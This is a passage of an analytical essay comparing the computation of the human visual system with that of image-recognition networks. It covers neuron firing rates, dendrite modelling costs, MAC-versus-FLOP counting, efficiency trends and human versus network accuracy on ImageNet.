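Most of the neurons outside the cortex are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. It has about 69 billion neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and it uses less than a tenth of the energy. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells, which have few synapses each. The table below shows the visual areas' shares with and without the neurons outside the cortex, along with the FLOP/s they imply if 10¹⁵ is enough for the whole brain:

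| Region and neuron count | Share of brain's neurons | Share of cortex's neurons | FLOP/s by brain share | FLOP/s by cortex share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, 3 × 10⁸ | 0.3% | 2% | 3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ |
| V1, 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.5% | 8% | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| V1, 3 × 10⁹ | 3% | 19% | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual cortex, 10⁹ | 1% | 6% | 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Visual cortex, 10¹⁰ | 12% | 63% | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

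Carlsmith's full range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so every figure in the last two columns could be up to 100 times higher or lower.

Which column to use depends on what takes up most of the computation. If most of it is used to decide when neurons fire, a granule cell in the cerebellum needs as much computation as a cortical neuron, and the brain share is correct. If most of it is used to process spikes at synapses, the cerebellum adds little to the total, and the cortex share is closer.

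The cortex share probably overstates V1's synapse count, though, because neurons are packed far more tightly in V1 than in other cortical areas and may well have fewer synapses each. V1's grey matter is about 1.8 millimetres thick in the chimpanzee. If human V1 is similarly thick, it fills about 9,500 cubic millimetres across both hemispheres, less than 1 percent of a 1.5-litre brain.

A wiring map makes it possible to check this without counting neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly half a billion synapses. At that density, human V1 would have about 5 × 10¹² synapses, or 0.5 to 5 percent of the brain's total. Human cortex is probably less densely wired than mouse cortex, so the true number may be lower. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, 5 × 10¹² synapses would require between 5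 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The middle of that range is about 10¹³, close to the estimate based on V1's share of the brain, assuming V1 has 1.3 billion neurons.

### How often neurons can afford to fire

The low firing rates come mainly from Peter Lennie's 2003 study of how much energy spikes use. Lennie estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose values that all tended to understate the energy used by a spike, the average rose only to 0.94. By his calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does.

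These figures rule out an average of 100 spikes per second. Kording multiplied 10 spikes per second by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 10¹⁵ operations per second, but his rate would be right only if Lennie's estimate were too low by a factor of 10 to 60. At Lennie's central rate, the brain's synapses receive about 1.6 × 10¹³ to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ spikes per second. If each of those spikes takes one FLOP, the brain needs at most that many FLOP/s.

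Evidence from the visual cortex also suggests a low average firing rate. Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings may miss large numbers of neurons that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in cat V1 may be of this kind. If a tenth of the cells fire twice a second and the rest hardly at all, the average is about 0.2 spikes per second, close to Lennie's figure.

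But Lennie's figure is an average over the whole cortex and over time, while the efficiency ratio depends on the rate in V1 while someone is looking at pictures. A busy region can temporarily use more than its share of energy if others use less. Energy also limits only the number of spikes, so we can infer little from it about how much computation each spike involves. Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites produce their own spikes 5 to 10 times as often as cell bodies do, and that these might account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. If dendritic spikes matter for what the neuron does, a budget that counts only spikes from the cell body leaves out most of the events.

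### What it takes to imitate one neuron

The highest estimates come from studies of dendrites. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the behavior of a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a cortical cell with a long, branching tree of dendrites. They fed random spikes into the model's 1,278 synapses and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes for each millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each captured 94.6 percent of the variance in voltage and predicted the spikes almost perfectly.

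Carlsmith worked out what this network costs for each millisecond of simulated time, and Beniaguev told him the result looked about right:

- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million MACs
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million MACs

Rounding up to 10 million MACs, or 20 million FLOPs, per millisecond gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. That is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for a V1 of 1.3 billion neurons. By this estimate, one neuron takes twice as much arithmetic as running the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 on ten pictures a second.

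Nearly all of the difficulty of imitating the detailed model comes from one type of receptor, NMDA, whose effect lasts a long time and depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound because they expect that a smaller network could do the same job, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Their target was also very strict. The network had to predict the neuron's voltage as well as the timing of each spike, but other neurons mostly receive only the spikes. The neuron they imitated was itself a computer model, driven by random inputs. Nobody can yet record all the inputs a neuron receives in a living brain, so it isn't clear how well the model matches a real cell there.

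Carlsmith adds that a system may be hard to predict without being able to do much. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which researchers would try to teach a living pyramidal neuron a task that their network could learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimate. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the neuron could succeed.

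Simpler networks have done fairly well on similar problems. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variance in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer network. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed model with over 90 percent accuracy, using inputs like those in a living brain and a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree. These results are less precise than Beniaguev's, and nobody knows how much precision the brain needs.

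Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a more general argument that dendrites add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron also has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises to 1,120 FLOPs, only 11 percent more. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of such functions can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

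This limit holds only if the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith budgets computation only for arriving spikes, and a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond. If the model also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, the computation would rise from about 1 FLOP per millisecond to about 1,000. The argument therefore supports Carlsmith's budget less than it first seems to, unless the model can skip branches that have received no input.

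Kording leans towards more complex neurons. Open Philanthropy recorded his hunch that a model would have to divide each neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces, each about ten micrometres long. He reasons that if the brain can signal to a synapse how to adjust, it can do the same for ion channels, so it probably tunes both. A neuron might then be equivalent to a three-layer network, which would raise his estimate for the brain from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ operations per second. He notes that current techniques are very bad at measuring changes in ion channels, so there is little direct evidence either way.

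Beniaguev's figure is 20,000 times Carlsmith's high estimate of the computation needed to determine when one neuron fires, so accepting it would overturn the whole compute estimate. It is better evidence of the computation needed to copy a detailed model closely than of the computation needed to see. The networks fitted to retinal cells have the same limitation, because they too were built to copy rather than to see.

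### Whether one can average over groups

Modelling every neuron separately may also be unnecessary. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain probably uses many neurons to represent the same quantity because a single neuron is too noisy to do it reliably. A computer doesn't have this problem, so it could store the quantity once. In 2017 Wärnberg and Kumar reported that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons can be described with about ten variables.

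If ten variables could replace every thousand neurons, 13 million variables could model the 1.3 billion neurons in V1. That is still about six variables for each of the two million fibres in the two optic nerves, so the model could in principle keep all the detail that the eyes send. If each variable needed no more arithmetic than a neuron does, the total arithmetic would fall by at least a factor of 100.

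However, the ten variables may partly reflect how experimenters study animals. Laboratory tasks are usually very simple, and a network may use only a few of its possible activity patterns to do them. V1 has to process any image, which could take many more. Kording accepts averaging only where quantities even out quickly, which he thinks happens over about ten micrometres but not across a whole neuron. Some researchers think the brain has organised itself so that averages are enough, but he thinks they have never shown much evidence for this.

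Counting a system's parts can greatly overestimate its computing capacity, as computer chips show. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can perform. When enthusiasts simulated the 6502, a simple 1970s processor, transistor by transistor, their program needed about a million cycles of a modern computer for each cycle of the original.

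Nobody knows whether neurons are more like a chip's transistors or its larger working units. Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high stronger than the arguments that it is too low, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary. He wrote that if he had more time, he would first look into averaging over groups of neurons.

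## What vision networks cost to run

N, the network's side of the ratio R, is easier to work out than the brain's side because it follows from the sizes of the network's layers. But published figures are easy to misread because many computer vision papers report multiply-accumulates (MACs) as FLOPs.

### Counting a forward pass

A convolutional layer reads a stack of grids of numbers and produces another stack. Engineers call each grid a channel, and a colour picture has three. To compute one number in one output channel, the layer takes a small patch from every input channel, multiplies it by a filter of weights and adds up the products. The number of MACs is therefore

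output height × output width × filter area × input channels × output channels

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, which includes ResNet-152. The first layer of ResNet-152 has filters of 7 by 7 pixels and turns a colour picture into 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers. That takes 112 × 112 × 49 × 3 × 64, or about 1.2 × 10⁸ MACs, 1 percent of the network's total of 1.13 × 10¹⁰. Deeper in the network, the number of channels doubles whenever the grid's height and width halve, which keeps the work per layer constant. For example, a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid needs 1.16 × 10⁸ MACs, and so does one with 128 channels on a 28 by 28 grid.

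Depthwise convolution is a variant that needs much less computation because each filter processes only one input channel. A second layer with 1 by 1 filters then mixes the channels. In the 64-channel example, the two layers together need about 1.5 × 10⁷ MACs, an eighth of the ordinary layer's total. Networks built for efficiency, such as EfficientNet, rely heavily on this method.

Vision transformers, the other main type of network, cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of d numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens, and one more token collects the result, so n = 197. In each block of the network, an attention step lets every token draw on every other token, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. *SPViT* (2021) breaks down the cost of a block, and the last column below works it out for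 ViT-B, a common size with d = 768:

| Step in one block | MACs | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tokens for attention and combining the output | 4nd² | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| Comparing every token with every other | n²d | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Adding up tokens according to those comparisons | n²d | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Feed-forward layers | 8nd² | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| Total | 12nd² + 2n²d | 1.45 × 10⁹ |

One pass through the 12 blocks of ViT-B takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). Attention's comparison of all tokens with each other accounts for only 4 percent of this, though its share grows with the number of tokens.

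A transformer uses nearly every weight once per token, so multiplying weights by tokens gives a quick estimate of its MACs. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, found a correlation of 0.994 between weights and FLOPs among transformers, but only 0.772 among convolutional networks. The correlation is weaker for convolutional networks because they use their early weights at thousands of positions and their last ones only once. EfficientNet-B2, for example, needs more arithmetic than AlexNet, although it has 9 million weights and AlexNet has 61 million.

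These counts leave out small items. For example, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) counts zero operations for the simple function applied after each weighted sum, which makes little difference to the total.

### One operation or two

Kaiming He and colleagues label their figures "FLOPs (multiply-adds)", so each of their FLOPs is one multiply-accumulate (MAC). Much of computer vision adopted this convention, often without the note in brackets. Chip makers count a MAC as two operations, as do Desislavov and colleagues. *Perceiver IO* (2021) also counts two, and notes that the other convention would halve its figures.

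The 10⁹ FLOPs that Carlsmith and others quote for EfficientNet-B2 is a count of multiply-adds (MACs), each of which is two FLOPs. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), the source of the figure, lists B2 at 1.0 billion and ResNet-152 at 11 billion. He et al. give 11 billion as ResNet-152's number of multiply-adds, so B2's figure must use the same unit. B2 therefore needs 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second, twice the rate in Carlsmith's calculation. The salamander retina network needs about as much arithmetic as B2 at ten images per second, rather than twice as much.

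The same problem affects CoAtNet-7, the largest classifier in the comparison. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists it at 2,586 billion FLOPs, but this figure counts MACs. The same table lists 55.4 billion FLOPs for DeiT-B, which has the same layers as ViT-B, on pictures 384 pixels wide. For the 577 tokens in such a picture, the formula above gives 55 billion MACs. CoAtNet-7 therefore needs 2.6 × 10¹² MACs, or 5.2 × 10¹² FLOPs. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the 2.6 × 10¹² figure as FLOPs and scales it up to 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, so its result should be twice as high.

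Dai and colleagues' table seems to count multiplications and additions separately for one network, the large transformer ViT-G/14. It lists 5,160 billion operations, a figure they read off a graph in another paper. ViT-G/14 has 1.84 billion weights and processes 1,370 tokens, which suggests about 2,500 billion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). The table therefore makes CoAtNet-7 appear to need half the operations of ViT-G/14, but the two need about the same.

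Recent papers are no more consistent in how they count FLOPs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of vision transformers from Meta and counts two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). Two 2026 papers use the smallest of these networks on images cut into 64 patches. *CanViT* gives 3.1 billion FLOPs for ViT-S, while *FOVI* gives 2.0 billion for the slightly larger ViT-S+. The larger network appears to need less computation only because *FOVI* reports MACs as FLOPs.

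Reaching a published accuracy can also take more computation than the figure for one pass suggests. AlexNet's creators averaged its predictions over ten crops of each picture, which takes ten passes. Kaiming He and colleagues got their best result, a top-five error of 3.57 percent, from an ensemble of several networks, and averaged scores over several picture sizes. To keep the comparison fair, Desislavov and colleagues use only accuracies from one network and one crop.

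### Cost against accuracy

ImageNet is the standard benchmark for classifiers, with 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which a network's first guess is correct, and top-five accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses. The table converts every figure to two FLOPs per MAC:

| Network | Released | Picture width in pixels | FLOPs per image | Top-1 accuracy |
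|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 224 | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 56.5% |
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 224 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | May 2019 | 260 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 80.1% |
| BiT-L | December 2019 | 480 | about 1.7 × 10¹² | 87.5% |
| CoAtNet-7 | June 2021 | 512 | 5.2 × 10¹² | 90.9% |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | August 2025 | 256 | 3.6 × 10¹² | close to ViT-H+ |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ | August 2025 | 224 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 87.1% |
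| DINOv3 ViT-S+ | August 2025 | 224 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 79.4% |
| ViT-H+ with eye-like sampling (*FOVI*) | February 2026 | 224 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 84.4% |

The networks in the first five rows are now outdated, but they include the ones people have used to compare machines with brains. EfficientNet-B2 became the usual choice because it needs very little computation and its top-five accuracy of 94.9 percent is close to a trained person's.

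Carlsmith based his middle value for k, the factor by which a network must grow to be fully human-level, on Google's BiT-L, which handles unfamiliar pictures better than B2. He set it at 100 because he took BiT-L to need about 100 times as much computation as B2. But BiT-L is a ResNet-152 with every layer four times as wide. Tan and Le point out that the computation in a convolution rises with the square of its width, so BiT-L needs 16 times the MACs of ResNet-152, or about 180 times those of B2, on pictures 224 pixels wide. The accuracy in the table was measured on pictures 480 pixels wide, which raises the figure to about 800 times. By Carlsmith's reasoning, his middle value should be between 200 and 800.

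The DINOv3 models need more arithmetic than older networks to reach similar accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-S+ needs six times as much as EfficientNet-B2 and is slightly less accurate. CoAtNet-2, from 2021, matches ViT-H+'s 87.1 percent with a tenth of the FLOPs. This is because the older networks were trained on labelled pictures to sort ImageNet's categories, while DINOv3 was trained on unlabelled images to provide general features for many tasks, including classification. Its extra arithmetic supports abilities that ImageNet doesn't measure, such as labelling individual pixels and estimating depth.

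That makes it hard to choose N for the ratio. A person's visual system is also general, which is a reason to use a network like ViT-H+. If the brain's work counted in R covers only classification, a specialised network like B2 is the better match. The two networks differ in computation by a factor of 170.

### What changes the cost at the same accuracy

Larger pictures raise the cost quickly and improve accuracy slowly. Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples a convolutional network's work. Dai and colleagues ran CoAtNet-3 at three sizes:

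| Picture width in pixels | FLOPs | Top-1 accuracy, trained on ImageNet only | Top-1 accuracy, trained first on a larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| 384 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 86.0% | 87.9% |

Six times the arithmetic improves accuracy by 1.5 points in one case and 0.3 in the other. Basing the estimate on the largest version therefore makes N several times higher, though that version scores only slightly better.

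The eye avoids some of this computation by seeing fine detail only at the centre of gaze. *FOVI* imitates this by sampling the picture densely in the middle and sparsely towards the edges, which reduces ViT-H+'s 196 patches to 64. This cuts the arithmetic to a third and lowers accuracy from 87.1 to 84.4 percent. Sampling around three different points takes as much arithmetic as processing the whole picture, but raises accuracy only to 85.3 percent. With ViT-S+, this sampling is slightly more accurate than a uniformly blurred picture that takes the same arithmetic, at 70.0 percent against 69.3. So far the method has saved much less arithmetic than the eye's heavy reliance on it might suggest. ImageNet may be a poor test of the method, since its photographs usually show one large object near the middle.

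Network design has made a bigger difference. Tan and Le had a computer search for small designs that scored well on accuracy × (FLOPs ÷ target)^−0.07, so a design with twice the FLOPs scored better only if its accuracy was at least 5 percent higher in relative terms. They then enlarged the winner, EfficientNet-B0, by increasing its depth, width and image size together. This raised accuracy from 77.3 to 81.1 percent for about four and a half times the FLOPs, while increasing only one of the three by the same number of FLOPs gave about 79 percent. EfficientNet-B1 needs a sixteenth of the FLOPs of ResNet-152 and is slightly more accurate. The differences among later designs were smaller. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) compares three networks with accuracies of 84.4 to 84.7 percent, and their FLOPs differ by at most a factor of 3.4.

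Better training raises a network's accuracy without adding computation per image, so a smaller network can match a larger one. Training on extra images raises EfficientNet-B1's accuracy from 79.1 to 81.5 percent. Reaching a similar score without them takes EfficientNet-B3, which needs 2.6 times as much arithmetic. CoAtNet-2 gains three percentage points from a larger training set.

In distillation, engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Meta trained DINOv3's ViT-7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, and then distilled it into smaller models. The largest, ViT-H+, has 840 million weights and performs nearly as well as ViT-7B. A transformer's arithmetic is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so ViT-H+ needs about an eighth as much. Much of the arithmetic in ViT-7B therefore helped with learning but was unnecessary for seeing. Some of the brain's synapses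 could also help with learning but be unnecessary for seeing.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little. In a convolutional network, the saving depends heavily on which parts are removed. One channel in the second layer of VGG-16, a large network from 2014, takes 58 million FLOPs, while one in its last convolutional layer takes 1.8 million. In a transformer, removing tokens saves the most, because every step in a block processes them. *SPViT* notes that removing attention heads affects less than 40 percent of the arithmetic. *LookupViT* (2024) compresses the 576 tokens of a 384-pixel picture to 25, does most of its processing on those, and reports better accuracy than the ordinary transformer with less than a third of the computation.

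Pruning saves less on networks that are already efficient. Google's compression tool Learn2Compress made a network 22 times smaller than Inception-v3, a large 2015 design, but only 4 times smaller than MobileNet, which engineers had designed for phones. Accuracy fell by 4.6 to 7 percent. Carlsmith expects that compression could shrink B2 somewhat further, but Tan and Le had already minimised its FLOPs.

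The standard operation count also affects the ratio by including multiplications by zero, which are common because many of the numbers passing between layers in many networks are exactly zero. The chip maker Cerebras says 50 to 98 percent of multiplications are wasted this way, so leaving them out would reduce N by a factor of 2 to 50. Carlsmith's budget for the brain counts an operation only when a spike arrives, and counting the network's operations the same way would lower N and raise R. The correction would change little for EfficientNet-B2, because EfficientNets use a smoother function than ResNets, which set every negative value to zero, and its output is almost never exactly zero.

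Low-precision arithmetic leaves the FLOP count unchanged but uses less energy per operation. Chips can run a network with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of the standard 32-bit ones, which take up two or four times as much memory. In Desislavov and colleagues' plot of FLOPs per joule for Nvidia chips by year, the T4, a mixed-precision inference chip from 2018, stood out. The 8-bit arithmetic estimated earlier for the brain would bring a similar saving, so R is fairest if both sides use the same precision.

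Reducing a network's FLOPs often doesn't reduce its running time by as much. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reports that EfficientNet-B0 processed 510 images per second on an Nvidia P40, while ResNet-50, with ten times the arithmetic, processed 536. In *Beyond MACs*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) built small test networks to isolate the cause. One with ordinary convolutions needed 463 million MACs and processed 12,722 images per second on a graphics chip, while one with depthwise convolutions needed only 42 million but processed 10,526. Depthwise layers spend more time fetching numbers from memory and make less use of a chip's ability to do many operations at once.

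But the result depends on the hardware. When Nottebaum and colleagues ran one image at a time on a desktop GPU, the depthwise network was three times as fast. On a CPU, Tan and Le found that EfficientNet-B1 was 5.7 times as fast as ResNet-152, about a third of the speedup that the FLOP counts would suggest. Estimates based on FLOPs therefore understate B1's running time relative to ResNet-152's.

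### How fast the cost has fallen

The cost of the most accurate network of each year rose steeply, from AlexNet's 1.4 billion FLOPs in 2012 to 1,040 billion in 2021 for EfficientNet-L2, which reached 90.2 percent. Over the same period, the cost of any given accuracy fell. Desislavov and colleagues found that a record-setting network usually needed a huge amount of computation, and that within a couple of years another network matched it with much less. The table pairs networks of similar accuracy:

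| Earlier network | Later network | Top-1 accuracy | FLOPs | Reduction | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, September 2014 | MobileNetV2, January 2018 | 71.6%, 72.0% | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁸ | 52 times | 7 months |
| GoogLeNet, September 2014 | MobileNetV2, January 2018 | 69.8%, 72.0% | 3.0 × 10⁹ to 6 × 10⁸ | 5 times | 17 months |
| ResNet-152, December 2015 | EfficientNet-B1, May 2019 | 77.8%, 79.1% | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.4 × 10⁹ | 16 times | 10 months |
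| BiT-L, December 2019 | CoAtNet-3, June 2021 | 87.5%, 87.6% | 1.7 × 10¹² to 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 24 times | 4 months |

The rate of progress depends on the starting point. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet appeared in the same month with accuracies two points apart, yet VGG-16 needed ten times the arithmetic. Starting from VGG-16 makes progress look more than twice as fast, but much of the difference comes from VGG-16's inefficient design. The same is true of BiT-L, whose developers aimed for accuracy and did not try to save FLOPs. A halving time of 10 to 17 months is a better summary of the 2010s. The computation needed to train a network to a fixed ImageNet accuracy also fell.

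The decline does not seem to have continued at that rate. In 2021, CoAtNet-2 reached 87.1 percent with 3.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, and none of the DINOv3 models in the table matches that. Researchers now have other goals, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how few FLOPs a classifier could need. They train large models to learn general features, and they design some small ones for speed. Nottebaum and colleagues designed their LowFormer networks, which reach 78.4 to 83.6 percent, to run quickly, and allowed more MACs where this saved time. EfficientMod networks take about as long to run as the larger LowFormers but use a fraction of the MACs.

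N therefore depends on the year the network was published. Using VGG-16 instead of MobileNetV2 would lower R by a factor of 52, with no change in what is known about the brain.

### Other visual tasks

Networks need more computation for tasks other than naming one object. In object detection, a network must find every object in a picture and draw a box around each. *EfficientDet* (2019) adapts EfficientNets to this task. Its D7 model scores 53.7 out of 100 on COCO, a standard benchmark that rewards both finding objects and placing the boxes accurately. D7 needs 325 billion multiply-adds (MACs), or 6.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. Carlsmith gives this as 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, which is again a MAC count. His conclusion that detection takes about 300 times as much computation as B2's classification still holds, because both figures are in MACs.

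Most of that factor comes from picture size. D7's pictures are 1,536 pixels wide and B2's are 260, so D7 processes 35 times as many pixels. It also does about nine times as much computation per pixel. D7 contains the classifier EfficientNet-B6, which needs 19 billion MACs for a picture 528 pixels wide and would need about 160 billion at D7's size. About half of D7's computation is therefore an ordinary classifier processing a very large picture. A person takes in only a small part of a scene at that level of detail in one glance, so 300 is probably too high for the extra computation that detection needs in a glance. Some detectors also need much less computation. *DynamicDet* (2023) lists the smallest EfficientDet at 2.5 billion MACs, with a score of 34.6.

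Segmentation, which labels every pixel, is similar. *CanViT* tested DINOv3 models on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes, with pictures 128 pixels wide. ViT-S scored 25.2 out of 100 with 3.1 billion FLOPs, and ViT-B scored 28.8 with 12 billion. The score measures how well the labelled areas overlap with the correct ones, and small pictures limit it because they lose fine boundaries. By the formula for transformers, ViT-B needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for a picture 512 pixels wide, 18 times as many as at 128 pixels.

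A network that processes each frame of a video separately needs N operations per frame, which is what the formula for R assumes at ten images per second. Recognising an action usually means comparing frames, though. If ViT-B processes 16 frames together, with 196 tokens each, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, 26 times as many as for one frame. Comparisons between tokens rise from 4 percent of the arithmetic for one frame to 40 percent. Designers avoid much of this extra computation by comparing only some of the tokens. A network that classifies still pictures does no computation for motion.

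General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need the most computation. A vision transformer first turns the picture into tokens, and a language model then processes these along with the text tokens. *When and What to Prune?* (2026), on models that control robots from camera images, uses the same formula for computation as for a vision transformer, with n as the total number of visual and other tokens. For a language model with 7 billion weights and 576 visual tokens, multiplying weights by tokens gives 4 × 10¹² MACs, or 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, to process the picture alone, which is 4,000 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs. Each word of the answer adds about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, seven times what B2 needs for a whole picture.

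*When and What to Prune?* reduces this computation by discarding visual tokens at three points in the network, so later layers process fewer. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. Much of the arithmetic in a vision-language model goes into language and general knowledge, which the visual cortex does not handle alone, so if N comes from such a model, the brain's side of the ratio has to include far more than the visual areas.

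## Experiments that compare people and networks

With five guesses per picture, EfficientNet-B2 gets 5.1 percent of ImageNet wrong. This matches the best-known human figure, which comes from one person who spent about a minute on each picture. The usual human rate of ten pictures a second comes from other experiments with easier tasks. Nobody has shown that people can reach that accuracy at that speed, so r and k depend on which experiment defines "matching people".

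### The human score on ImageNet

Russakovsky and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), built a web page that showed one test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each. Annotators picked five categories for each picture. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 percent of those wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8 percent of the same pictures wrong. Another annotator practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

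About 37 percent of the better annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, in a test with more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24 percent came from not knowing that a category existed. Small or thin objects caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors but none of the annotator's. Both annotators labeled 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 percent of these. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 204 pictures was 4.9 percent.

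*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network to beat the human error rate of 5.1 percent, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The scoring was also generous because it allowed five guesses per image. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a correct answer.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They allowed only one guess but accepted any correct label, because many pictures show several things. One photograph with the official label "picket fence" is mostly of a bride and groom. Three people determined the acceptable answers by judging 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 pictures. Five of the researchers then trained for two months with a 400-page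 guide and took 28 days to label 2,000 pictures. Half of these came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by copying the original procedure.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest human score | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Highest human score | 97.3% | 96.7% |

In 2020, the best network was as accurate as trained people on the original test but less accurate than all five of them on a near copy of it. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99 percent on both tests, while the best network scored 95 percent on the original and 89 percent on the copy.

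The gap on the original test has since closed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, scored hundreds of networks on the same multi-label version. Of these, 111 fell within the human range and four scored above it, all from the EVA family. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best networks score above 97 percent. The reviewers who checked the remaining "mistakes" for that study decided that nearly half were not mistakes, though 40 percent were obviously wrong to a human.

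Label errors now limit what the benchmark can measure. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that at least 6 percent of the validation labels were wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes an earlier correction in which five crowd workers judged each set of proposed labels, but only for pictures on which some network disagreed with the official label, so it would have missed wrong labels that every network agreed with. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the validation set from scratch and found about 12 percent of the labels wrong. A third of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

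Correcting the labels helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because a network trained on ImageNet's categories also learns ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes. On pictures with a single correct label that differs from the old one, GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, was right 46 percent of the time and EVA-02 36 percent. The specialised classifiers still score much higher overall. Volkov and colleagues give no score for people on the new labels, but they say that vision-language models now routinely match or beat untrained crowd workers at labelling.

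The last few points of a network's ImageNet accuracy are weak evidence that it sees as well as a person, because label noise is about as large as the differences in accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 ties with the human when allowed five guesses, but probably does worse with one. Shankar and colleagues found that multi-label accuracy is typically 8.9 points above top-1 accuracy, which would put B2's multi-label accuracy at about 89 percent, below that of all five people.

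### How many pictures a second

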